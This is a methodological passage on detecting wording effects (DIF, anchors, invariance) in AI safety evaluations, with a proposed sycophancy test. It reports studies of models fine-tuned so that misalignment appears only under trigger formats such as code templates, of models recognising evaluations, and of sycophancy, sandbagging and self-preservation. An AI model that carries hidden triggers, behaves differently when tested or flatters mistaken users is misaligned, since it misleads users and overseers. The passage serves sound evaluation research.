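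That ratio still combines the general effect of the wording with its specific effect on this item. In an invented example, 24 models refuse only the original version of a request and 6 refuse only the rephrased version, a ratio of 4. On the anchors, which the models also answered in both wordings, the ratio is 2. The new wording therefore halved the odds of refusal in general and halved them again for this request. The calculation assumes that the general effect is the same for every model and every anchor. A model's lasting tendency to refuse or answer a particular request cancels out, because it affects both of the model's answers.

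With many items, a mixed logistic model does the same job and lets the general effect differ between models. In R's lme4 package, the command is:

`glmer(refused ~ item * wording + (1 + wording | model) + (1 | model:item), family = binomial)`

The interactions between item and wording are the DIF effects. By default, R reports them relative to the first item, usually the first in alphabetical order. That item becomes the only anchor without any warning, and if the rewording affected it, every other item will appear to have shifted. The tester should recalculate the effects relative to a set of deliberately chosen anchors.

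### Choosing anchors

The safest anchors are items the tester has reason to trust before seeing the results, such as requests whose paraphrases every reviewer judged equivalent. Using more anchors makes the matching more precise but raises the risk of including a faulty one.

If the tester doesn't know which items to trust, a common approach is purification:

1. Match the models on all the items and test each item for DIF.
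2. Drop the flagged items from the matching score.
3. Repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing.

The next table shows two invented ten-item tests. A shift is the change in an item's log odds of refusal when the items are rephrased, and the tester flags shifts larger than 0.5. The model's underlying caution has not changed. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that matching on a set of items makes their average shift appear to be zero.

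| | Three items shift | Six items shift |
|---|---|---|
| True shifts | −1.0 for three, 0 for seven | −1.0 for six, 0 for four |
| Apparent shifts in round 1 | −0.7 and +0.3 | −0.4 and +0.6 |
| Flagged items | The three that shifted | The four that did not |
| Apparent shifts in round 2 | −1.0 and 0 | 0 and +1.0 |

Purification works in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, it converges on exactly the wrong items, and the final result looks just as tidy. The answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they are equally consistent with a general fall in caution that didn't affect four of the items. Wallin and Huang warn that reaching a stable list doesn't prove that the remaining items are invariant.

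Regularised methods choose the anchors and estimate the DIF in a single step. They look for the model that minimises

$$-\ell + \lambda \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, δⱼ is the shift in item *j*, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises shifts. The penalty pushes small shifts to exactly zero, and those items act as anchors. This also depends on most items being unaffected. Ordinary confidence intervals from the final model are usually too narrow because the same data selected the anchors. Choosing the anchors with half of the models and testing for DIF with the other half avoids that problem.

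A large study will also produce false alarms. Forty items in seven new wordings require 280 tests, of which about 14 would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/*m*, and flags that item and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. With 40 tests, a lone small p-value has to be 0.00125 or less to be flagged, so the item with p = 0.005 in the first example would not be flagged on its own.

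Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by rerunning the whole analysis 50 times with random samples of students in place of the chatbots. Any item the analysis flagged in these runs was a mistake. A tester studying rephrasing can do something similar by running the original wording twice and labelling one set of answers "rephrased".

An item can also be flagged because the tester matched the models on the wrong trait. Suppose a polite wording makes models less cautious about medicine but not about weapons. If the tester matches models on a single caution score, all the medical items may appear to have DIF, even though each still measures caution about medicine well. This is a risk for safety tests, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three traits to describe eight safety benchmarks.

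A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty, but it is a reason to reread the paraphrase and repeat the test. A flagged item's effect on the total score depends on the other items. If the refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points on each of five requests out of 40, the overall rate falls by 2.5 points. If it also rises by 20 points on each of another five, the overall rate doesn't change.

### When most items shift

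Some changes to a prompt leave no untouched items to serve as anchors. The task instruction and the symbols for the answer options are part of the prompt for every item, so changing either could affect all of them. In the questionnaire study by Schwager and colleagues, changing either one shifted the answers of most of the 13 small models more than paraphrasing the item did.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, explain that when DIF is widespread, a change in the items becomes harder to distinguish from a change in the trait. A regularised method may still flag only a few items, because the penalty favours such results whether or not they are correct.

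In the simplest item response model, where all items separate models equally sharply, the tester can still compare pairs of items. If the log odds of refusal fall by 1.2 for a request about locks and by 0.4 for one about medication, the difference of 0.8 doesn't depend on any change in general caution. It shows that the wording affected the two requests differently, but not which of them has the problem. The tester can also repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. If none do, it's better to report the change in refusal rates as a change in behaviour without claiming to know its source.

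### PrismEval: thousands of prompt configurations as groups

The existing application of differential item functioning closest to rephrasing is PrismEval, from the University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*. It treats each prompt configuration as a group and looks for tasks that become unusually easy or hard in some configurations. The dissertation applies it to the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations from DOVE, a collection of multiple-choice results under varied instructions and formats.

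Standard DIF methods can't cope with that many groups. With 100 items, for example, a separate difficulty for each item in each configuration would mean estimating 600,500 numbers. PrismEval instead estimates a main effect for each prompt variable, such as the order of the options, and treats what is left over as a random item effect. Wallin and Huang give the general form of a related model for demographic groups. Applied to prompts, it would be

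$$b_{jw} = \beta_{j0} + \beta_{j1}x_{w1} + \beta_{j2}x_{w2} + \dots + u_{jw}$$

where b is the difficulty of item *j* under configuration *w*, the first β is the item's baseline difficulty, and each x is 1 if the configuration has a certain feature and 0 if not. The other βs are the effects of those features, and u is the leftover, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of ω for that item. Suppose that a new instruction makes an item 0.3 harder and reversing the options makes it 0.2 harder. The model then predicts an increase of 0.5 when both change. If the item actually becomes 1.4 harder, the leftover is 0.9. An item with a large ω reacts to particular combinations in ways that the separate features don't explain.

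Random effects also stabilise the estimate for a configuration with few answers by pulling it towards the prediction from the main effects. PrismEval adds a penalty and fits the model with an approximate algorithm that can handle thousands of groups.

A study has to combine different features systematically to separate their effects. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of benchmark items that are sensitive to test settings, crosses four prompt templates with six orders of the answer options. It adds two templates that score each option separately, so that the order can't matter, making 26 configurations in total. The researchers left out a template that needed approximate matching to read the answers, because they couldn't have told scoring errors from real sensitivity.

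PrismEval also has to allow for prompts that change the respondent as well as the item. Adding solved examples to a prompt may improve a model's performance on every question, and it may make one question especially easy because an example resembles it. Similarly, putting requests inside a role-play might make a model less cautious in general while also removing the one word that triggered a refusal in a particular request. With equally sharp items, both changes can appear in one equation:

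$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{refuse}) = (\theta_m + s_{mw}) - (b_j + u_{jw})$$

Here s is the change in model *m*'s caution under wording *w*, and u is the change in item *j*. As in factor analysis, the data can't separate a change in s from an equal change in every u without a further assumption. In the general form above, the leftover effects average zero, so a shift common to all items can't count as item-specific changes. This convention is sensible, but it serves the same purpose as choosing anchors and can fail in the same way.

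Some models' scores were consistently more sensitive to the prompt than others', and the dissertation attributes the few unusual shifts in task difficulty to ambiguity in the tasks. If refusals behave similarly, most items could serve as anchors and testers could rewrite the ambiguous ones. However, the penalty itself makes a short list of unusual tasks more likely. The data also measure ability rather than disposition, and many of the configurations change the format or the order of the options instead of the phrasing. In simulations, PrismEval recovered the true values accurately only with enough configurations, and eight wordings might be too few.

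The dissertation also introduces the Group Exponential Lasso, a penalty for studies with many groups. Standard penalties treat each combination of item and group separately, while this one uses evidence from the same item in other groups. A small shift under one wording is therefore more believable if the item also shifts under others. In simulations, the method detected small effects that standard penalties missed. It could suit a study with dozens of wordings, though it was developed for human test-takers.

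### Translations and model families

Two other studies from 2026 applied DIF methods to language models. Neither tested paraphrases, and both measured ability.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared translations in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They ran 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. For each language, they fitted an item response model and used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining item was unusually easy or hard compared with its English version.

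On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These shares exclude the anchors and, if no anchor shifted, correspond to about 36% and 24% of all items. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. Across both benchmarks, the probability of a correct answer typically shifted by about 22 percentage points, or 38 points among the flagged items.

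The true rates could be lower, because the standard errors treat the models as independent and many models on public leaderboards are closely related. The rates also depend on the choice of anchors. In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues say that matching models on ability across languages is ill-defined, since the language affects how well they perform. The anchors avoid this problem by defining what counts as equal ability.

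The researchers tested only for changes in difficulty. They couldn't find stable anchors for discrimination (how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones) because it varied too much between languages. A study of rephrasing with about 100 models may likewise be able to detect uniform DIF but have trouble detecting non-uniform DIF.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) grouped models by family (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and looked for items that favoured one family over another after adjusting for the models' general abilities. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. They selected the items using models from one set of uploaders, then re-ranked models from other uploaders.

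Overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But many pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places:

| Benchmark | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

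The last column serves as a control, because shortening a benchmark reverses some close comparisons whichever items the tester drops. On WinoGrande, shortening alone explains the whole effect. A tester who removes items with DIF after a rewording study should use the same control before concluding that those items distorted the ranking.

On the other four benchmarks, family differences explain only part of the extra reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random items. The increase was 7 to 18 points larger for models from different families. Zheng and Yang warn that they may not have adjusted for every difference in ability.

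It can be hard to tell why an item has DIF. The family effects were partly reproducible. Among the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half of the data, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But when two language models compared 250 of the consistently affected items with similar unaffected ones, none of the ten content features they checked reliably separated the two sets. Rewordings may be easier to diagnose, because the tester knows which words changed.

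### Judge prompts as items

Choi and colleagues turned the usual arrangement around to study judge models. The texts being judged are the respondents, their quality is the latent trait, and each version of the judge's prompt is an item. Because judges give ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, they used the graded response model:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

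This is the probability that the judge gives text *j* a rating of at least *k* under prompt *p*. The threshold β is the quality at which the text has an even chance of reaching that rating, and α measures how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. If a rewording makes the judge stricter, the thresholds rise.

One study tested seven judge models at temperature zero with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the texts by the rating they received and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within each group. They then divided the standard deviation of that figure across the four prompts by its mean, and counted a result below 0.10 as acceptable.

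No judge was acceptable on every criterion. GPT-4o scored 0.06 when rating the fluency of summaries, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. Judges of images were much less consistent, with scores from 0.16 to 1.32, even though their reliability coefficients were between 0.80 and 0.96. These coefficients reflect how precisely the fitted model estimates quality, so they can be high even when the prompts behave differently.

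Choi and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions improve consistency and that asking the judge to reason step by step improves it further. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounds, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when reasoning was added. But for GPT-4o-mini, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions made the score worse on all five dialogue criteria. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because each prompt had only four versions.

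The consistency score can also miss a uniform shift in ratings. If a rewording made a judge give every text one point less, and no text was already at the bottom of the scale, the same texts would still be grouped together. The variation within each group would stay the same, so the score would show no inconsistency. Comparing the thresholds between prompts would reveal the change. The thresholds matter more for a safety score, because a stricter judge can greatly raise the reported rate of harmful answers.

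## Applying the methods to safety-relevant dispositions

Before comparing wordings, a tester has to find out whether the items measure one trait or several. Two studies from 2026 got different results for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe how models differ on eight safety benchmarks, while *Pressure Reveals Character* found one general factor across 37 alignment-related behaviours.

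### One safety trait or several?

| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | *Pressure Reveals Character* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Eight existing benchmarks, one answer per prompt | 904 scenarios, many with several turns |
| Scores per model | 8 | 37 |
| Models in the analysis | 134 | 24 |
| Main result | Three factors, 77% of variance | One component, 60% of variance |
| Variance explained by one factor | 47% | 60% |
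| Scoring | Each benchmark's own method | One judge model, from 1 to 5 |

The fair comparison is between 47% and 60%, because the 77% is for three factors together. But these two figures come from different methods. The 60% is from a principal component analysis, which also counts variance specific to a single behaviour and so tends to give a higher figure than a factor analysis of the same data.

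The evidence for a general factor comes from only 24 models. The 37 behaviours had an average pairwise correlation of 0.54, but with so few models the 95% interval around a correlation of that size runs from 0.17 to 0.77. Random data of the same shape can produce a first component that covers 14% of the variance, so the study could hardly have detected factors smaller than that. The larger sample doesn't settle the number of factors either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that some criteria favoured two factors, and they regard only "at least two" as a firm conclusion.

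The choice of items probably explains much of the disagreement. One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, consists of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests in two other benchmarks did worse on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. *Pressure Reveals Character* gives a top mark only to answers that are both appropriate and helpful. A model that refuses everything shouldn't do well on that scale, but combining caution and usefulness into one score hides the trade-off between them. One judge model also gave all the scores, so a general bias towards one model's style would raise that model's scores on all 37 behaviours.

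The scoring method may have created one of the three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm. This factor is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, in which a script looks for fixed phrases. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with the other refusal benchmarks. The factor may partly reflect whether models phrase their refusals in a way the script recognises.

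The general factor also correlates with capability. Across 19 models, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability benchmarks, was 0.72 (interval 0.39 to 0.88), which means they share 52% of their variance (interval about 16% to 78%). This is a problem for rephrasing studies because weak models may misunderstand an unusual wording. Their scores would then change more than those of strong models, and the loadings could differ between wordings for reasons unrelated to safety. A few comprehension questions in each wording would help detect this.

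A narrower disposition is more likely to be a single trait. Zhang and colleagues analysed only refusals of harmful requests, and their data strongly favoured one factor. They infer that models refuse different kinds of harmful request through a shared mechanism. Correlations between models can't show that, because a developer who trains a model to refuse one kind usually trains it to refuse the others too. But a tester who wants to compare wordings only needs the items to correlate, whatever the reason.

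Neither of the two larger studies repeated its factor analysis under a second wording. In the benchmark data, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests stylistic robustness, loads on the same factor as two ordinary refusal benchmarks. This is a small hint that the factor may hold across styles, but the analysis didn't pair the benchmark's prompts with plain versions of the same requests, so it can't show whether each item works the same way in both styles.

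### Factors that replicate across models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) got around the shortage of models by making variants of Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They pushed each model towards one trait at a time using system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then measured all the other traits. The 73 to 89 variants of each model served as the respondents in a factor analysis of 19 traits.

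They found three factors in each model. One joins narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Another sets agreeableness and care for the user against punitiveness. The last combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. To compare the factors between models, Hunter and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

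where λ and λ′ are an item's loadings in the two analyses. All the coefficients were at least 0.92. Random data reached 0.58 at the 95th percentile, and researchers conventionally treat 0.85 as a sign of the same factor.

A coefficient of 0.92 is compatible with a serious failure of metric invariance. If four items each have a loading of 0.8 under one wording, and another wording lowers one loading to 0.2 but leaves the rest unchanged, the congruence is 0.93. The coefficient also ignores intercepts, so it can't detect a wording that makes models refuse particular items less often. The result is best read as evidence that the general pattern of factors is similar. Some of that similarity may arise because all three models received the same training examples and two of them are versions of one model.

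Sycophancy loaded at 0.73 on the same factor as narcissism and power-seeking, so it isn't just friendliness. Self-preservation barely loaded on any factor in the same study, and in *Pressure Reveals Character* it was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading on the general factor (−0.11). Because self-preservation fit poorly in two studies with such different respondents, a tester choosing items shouldn't assume that it belongs on a general safety scale.

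### Rare failures, ceilings and conversations

The worst failures are often too rare for a factor analysis. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful material and then on 10,000 harmless chats. Under a prompt resembling the harmful material, the models still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, or about ten in 2,400. At that rate, a tester who collected 100 answers would have a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned ones, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

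Rare failures also distort correlations. If two out of 100 models fail one item and 20 fail another, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.29, even if both models that fail the first also fail the second. An ordinary factor analysis may therefore group items by how often models fail them instead of by what they measure. A threshold model for yes-or-no scores avoids this in principle, but two failures are too few to estimate it reliably. It's more sensible to report very rare failures as counts. If *n* independent answers contain no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%.

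Scores near the ceiling cause a similar problem. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) had an average score of 4.83 out of 5 and a loading of only 0.23 on the general factor. Sandbagging may be unrelated to the other behaviours, or the models' scores for it may have been too alike for a relationship to show.

The researchers dropped 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score. That is reasonable with one wording, but it would be a mistake in a rephrasing study, because an item that every model passes when the request is blunt and half of them fail when it is polite shows the effect of wording that the study is testing for. The tester should drop an item only if it doesn't vary under any wording. If it varies under just one, a factor model can't compare its loadings across wordings, but the difference in failure rates is still worth reporting.

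Conversations with several turns raise another problem. Many of the 904 scenarios include a follow-up message that the model receives only if it has already begun to give way. If a polite opening makes a model waver slightly, the model then faces extra pressure that it would otherwise have avoided, so a small effect of wording can grow into a large one. There are two ways round this:

- **A fixed script.** Every model gets every message, whatever it replied before. Some of the messages may then fit the conversation badly.
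- **A shared history.** The tester writes the earlier turns, including the model's replies, and rewords only the final message. This gives a clean comparison, but the model may never have said what the history attributes to it.

Rewording each turn of a conversation separately soon becomes impractical, since three user messages with four wordings each produce 64 versions. It's easier to word every user message in the same style and score the conversation as one item, since its replies depend on each other.

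### When the wording reveals a test

A rephrasing can make a request look more or less like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

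This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that detecting a test, changing behaviour and being controllable were only weakly related. Only one of 15 correlations between such measures was significant. A model's detection score is therefore weak evidence of whether its test results are misleading.

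Measures of whether a model recognises an evaluation also depend on wording. One common method looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates prompts announcing an evaluation from other prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that changing the prompts used changes how models rank, and can reverse the conclusion about whether recognition increases with model size. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with asking models directly, since the questions that worked best for one model could work poorly for another. All the judges in their study also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the score partly depends on which model wrote the transcript.

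Suppose a formal wording makes every item look like a test, so models become more careful. The measurement may still be invariant, but it would be a poor guide to how the models treat ordinary users. Testers can ask several models how test-like each wording seems and check whether caution rises with those ratings. They can also base some wordings on messages from real users.

### Rephrasings and changes of fact

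A test needs both rephrasings and some changes that ought to alter the answer, because a model that ignores most of its input can pass a test made only of rephrasings.

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) built such pairs from 351 safety dilemmas. Each dilemma has a safe choice that becomes harmful when an update is added. In one of their separate examples, a process is writing heavily to a file server, apparently as part of a nightly archiving job, so the cautious response is to log it and wait for review. The update reveals that the process is overwriting files and giving them the extension ".locked", so the right response is now to stop it immediately.

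On average, the 12 models kept the safe option after the update in 32.4% of the cases where they had chosen it in the original dilemma. On everyday commonsense questions with similar updates, the figure was 15.1%. High scores on the original dilemmas were a poor predictor of how often a model would keep its answer. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model got more than 90% right before the update, but the rate of keeping the old answer afterwards ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

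The gap between safety and commonsense may be smaller than it looks. The writing instructions required commonsense updates to support one new answer unambiguously, while safety updates could be ethically complex. This difference seems to weaken Choi and Kwon's result, because updates that are easier to follow would themselves lower the commonsense figure. Choi and Kwon suggest that the easier commonsense updates strengthen the result. In a comparison of 73 more closely matched pairs on four models, the gap was 11.9 percentage points, and two of the models accounted for most of it.

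Failing to change an answer isn't always a mistake. When the system prompt said that the update was unverified, the average rate of this failure among seven models rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Some of that rise may be justified, because a report's reliability is a fact about the situation. This is a reason to decide before the test which facts should matter and how much the model should trust them.

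Adding a social cue to a prompt does more than rephrase it but doesn't change the facts. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same personal dilemmas and opinions in eight versions. In some versions the user was confident, upset or looking for reassurance, and one included an instruction to judge independently. Huang and colleagues argue that a model should adapt its tone to such cues but keep its judgement the same. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models agree more, and the instruction to judge independently tended to make them agree less.

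Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions on which the model's verdict differs. If *k* of the eight answers are sycophantic, the score for that item is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

A model that sides with the user in seven versions and changes its answer only when told to judge independently scores 7/28, or 0.25. A model that judges independently in seven versions and sides with the user only when the user wants reassurance gets the same score, although it behaves much better. Huang and colleagues also report the direction of the effects, which distinguishes the two cases. Leaving the instruction to judge independently out of the sensitivity score would be clearer still, since models ought to follow it.

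### What a standard format can miss

Dubiński and colleagues show how much misalignment a test in one format can miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chats and insecure code, which contains security flaws the user didn't ask for. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The models trained on the mixtures seemed fine on standard questions, giving misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code.

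The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to answer in a Python template. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 25.0% for that mixture, and it was 22.3% even when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. A factor analysis of the standard answers would have found nothing, because they contained almost no misbehaviour.

A prompt with similar wording can trigger the behaviour even if its meaning is different. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. They did so at substantial rates when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, though the results differed greatly between training runs.

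The researchers deliberately trained these models to misbehave, so the experiments don't show how common such triggers are in ordinary models. They suggest that a set of wordings should include unusual formats, such as code templates, not just polite and blunt versions of the same sentence. Outside testers usually don't know what a model's training data looked like, so they can't be sure they have found the format that triggers the misbehaviour.

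*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) adds evidence from models without such training, using harmful requests written in five surface forms with the same intent. One form exposed on average about 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five forms exposed together, and three forms exposed about 85%. More attempts will find more failures even if wording has no effect, so the researchers also reran the original form to measure how often the safety verdict changed by chance.

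### A plan for testing agreement with a mistaken user

Nobody appears to have published a test of scalar invariance for a safety disposition across paraphrases, so the plan below is untested. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they compare languages. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports the full sequence of invariance tests, though it compares simulated men and women and does not measure a safety disposition. CFI barely changed when the researchers held the loadings equal (0.954 to 0.953), but it fell to 0.932 when they also held the intercepts equal, which is too large a drop to support scalar invariance under the usual rule.

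Agreement with a mistaken user is a good disposition to start with because models differ on it. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, average sycophancy scores ranged from 2.81 to 4.95, so most models aren't at the ceiling.

The test should measure only whether the model accepts a false claim that it could have corrected. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that people distinguish uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement when they rate a chatbot's conversations. Three factors fitted their ratings much better than one. Because the study analysed people's ratings of chatbots, it doesn't show how language models differ, but it is a reason to score agreement separately from flattery and enthusiasm.

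**Items.** The tester writes about 40 questions with clear answers, covering arithmetic, dates, short passages and common misconceptions. Each question has a neutral version, in which the user makes no claim, and three others. This is an invented example:

| Version | What the user says | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken user | The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 15:35 | Correct the time to 15:45 |
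| Correct user | The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 15:45 | Agree |
| Changed fact | The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at 15:35 | Agree |

The correct-user version detects models that always agree or always object. The changed-fact version repeats the mistaken user's claim but makes it true, so a model must read the details to do well.

The neutral version shows whether the model knows the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images, tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without pressure. This is sensible, but it gave the five models different sets, with only 23 of the 136 questions common to all of them. It's better to use a pilot to find questions that nearly every model can answer, and then give all the models the same set.

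Eight wordings can differ in sentence structure, formality, order and layout. At least two should imitate real users' messages, and one should use an unusual format such as a code template. All eight should express the same level of user certainty, and they should either all state the claim or all ask about it. Dubois and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that statements, expressed certainty and first-person phrasing can all increase sycophancy.

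A tester who also wants to study pressure should treat it as a separate facet and write several versions of each kind, because a single version would mix up the effect of the pressure with the effect of its wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* covers five pressure conditions in four wordings each. The estimated variance was 0.45 between paraphrases of the same condition and 1.43 between models. The typical effect of a paraphrase was therefore a little over half as large as the typical difference between models, though five models give only a rough estimate of that difference.

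**Respondents.** The plan needs two samples:

- **About six models that people might deploy.** These answer everything. With 40 questions in four versions, eight wordings and five runs, that is 6,400 answers per model.
- **About 100 models for the factor analysis.** Zierahn and colleagues found models from 49 families, so this means roughly two per family. With two wordings and three runs, each model gives 960 answers.

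Even 100 models are too few to compare the loadings of single items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their equation separately to each half of their models. The 25 AdvBench items that separated models most sharply in one half kept only 28% of that sharpness in the other. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. Because the estimates vary this much between samples under the same wording, a difference between wordings would be hard to interpret. The tester should therefore average the 40 mistaken-user items into four groups of ten for the factor analysis.

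A judge model uses an answer key to score each answer as agreeing, correcting or unclear. It is given the original question, but not the wording that the tested model received. People check a sample of answers to every wording, because judge models may make more errors on some wordings than on others. Tone is scored separately.

**Order of analyses.** Each step depends on the ones before it.

1. **Check the data.** Compare unclear answers across wordings, and confirm that models still know the answers to the neutral versions. If a wording makes the neutral questions harder, it has changed more than the phrasing.
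2. **Count the changes.** For each of the six models, report how often agreement with the mistaken user changes between wordings and in which direction, alongside the variation between repeated runs. This result is useful even if every later step fails.
3. **Separate judgement from readiness to agree.** Suppose a model agrees with 95% of correct users and 30% of mistaken ones under one wording, and with 98% and 45% under another. Treating agreement with correct users as hits and agreement with mistaken ones as false alarms, d′ is 2.17 under the first wording and 2.18 under the second, while the threshold falls from −0.56 to −0.96. The model distinguishes true claims from false ones as well as before, but agrees more readily with everyone.
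4. **Estimate the variance components.** These show whether more items, wordings or runs would improve the measurement most.
5. **Look for a single trait.** In the larger sample, fit a one-factor model to the mistaken-user items under each wording. If arithmetic and misconceptions form separate factors, analyse them separately. If no simple model fits, stop here and report the results of the earlier steps.
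6. **Test invariance.** Compare the loadings and then the intercepts across the two wordings, keeping each model's answers paired. Then test whether the average level of the trait changed, and how strongly the two levels correlate.
7. **Find the items responsible.** Check individual questions for DIF, using anchors that the reviewers chose before seeing any results, and reread the paraphrases of any that stand out.
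8. **Compare the scores with behaviour.** Have the six models hold longer conversations in which a user makes a mistake in passing, for example while planning a journey, and check whether the models with higher test scores also let more of these mistakes stand.

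## How much invariance is enough for which decision

A tester rarely needs every analysis in that plan. A company with a limit on harmful answers can just count them. A researcher who claims that polite requests make models less cautious also needs evidence that the items measure caution the same way when the requests are polite.

| Decision | Invariance across wordings | Coefficient or error estimate | Stability checks |
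|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Metric, if all models answer the same wordings | Ranking coefficient, minimum detectable difference | Trait correlation between wordings; how often close models swap places |
| Comparing levels | Scalar for the trait, strict for raw scores | Absolute coefficient | Same result with several sets of anchors |
| Tracking one model across versions | Not testable with one model, so keep items, wordings and scoring fixed | Standard error of the paired change | Rerun the old version; add new wordings |
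| Passing a release limit | None, because the limit concerns behaviour | Upper confidence limit on failures | Failure rate under each wording |
| Relying on behaviour in use | No level is enough | Correlation between test scores and behaviour in use | Wordings from real users; monitoring after release |

A ranking can stay the same when a wording lowers every model's score equally. Equal loadings across wordings don't guarantee a stable ranking, because models can still change order on the trait. If each developer tests its own model with its own prompt, a prompt that lowers some item scores affects only that developer's model, so comparing the models requires scalar invariance.

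*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance does not fully justify comparing raw averages for yes-or-no items and rating scales, although many researchers believe it is enough for that too. In the earlier threshold example, a model with a caution level of 1 refused 91% of the time. If a new wording doubled the error variance, the rate would fall to 83%, even though the model's caution, the loading and the threshold stayed the same.

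Comparing two individual models that answered different wordings is harder still. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that equal total scores imply equal expected trait levels only if the groups also have the same trait average and the same omega. The best estimate of a model's trait lies between its own score and the average for its wording. Suppose omega is 0.8 under both wordings, and average caution is 0 under the blunt wording and −0.5 under the polite wording. Two models that both score 1 then have expected levels of 0.8 and 0.7. If omega were 0.5, the difference would be 0.25 instead of 0.1.

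When comparing versions of one model, the tester should rerun the old version alongside the new one, in case the judge model or the service has changed since the last test. New wordings help because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. If the change in refusal rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across requests, testing 40 requests gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

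### Where the usual thresholds come from

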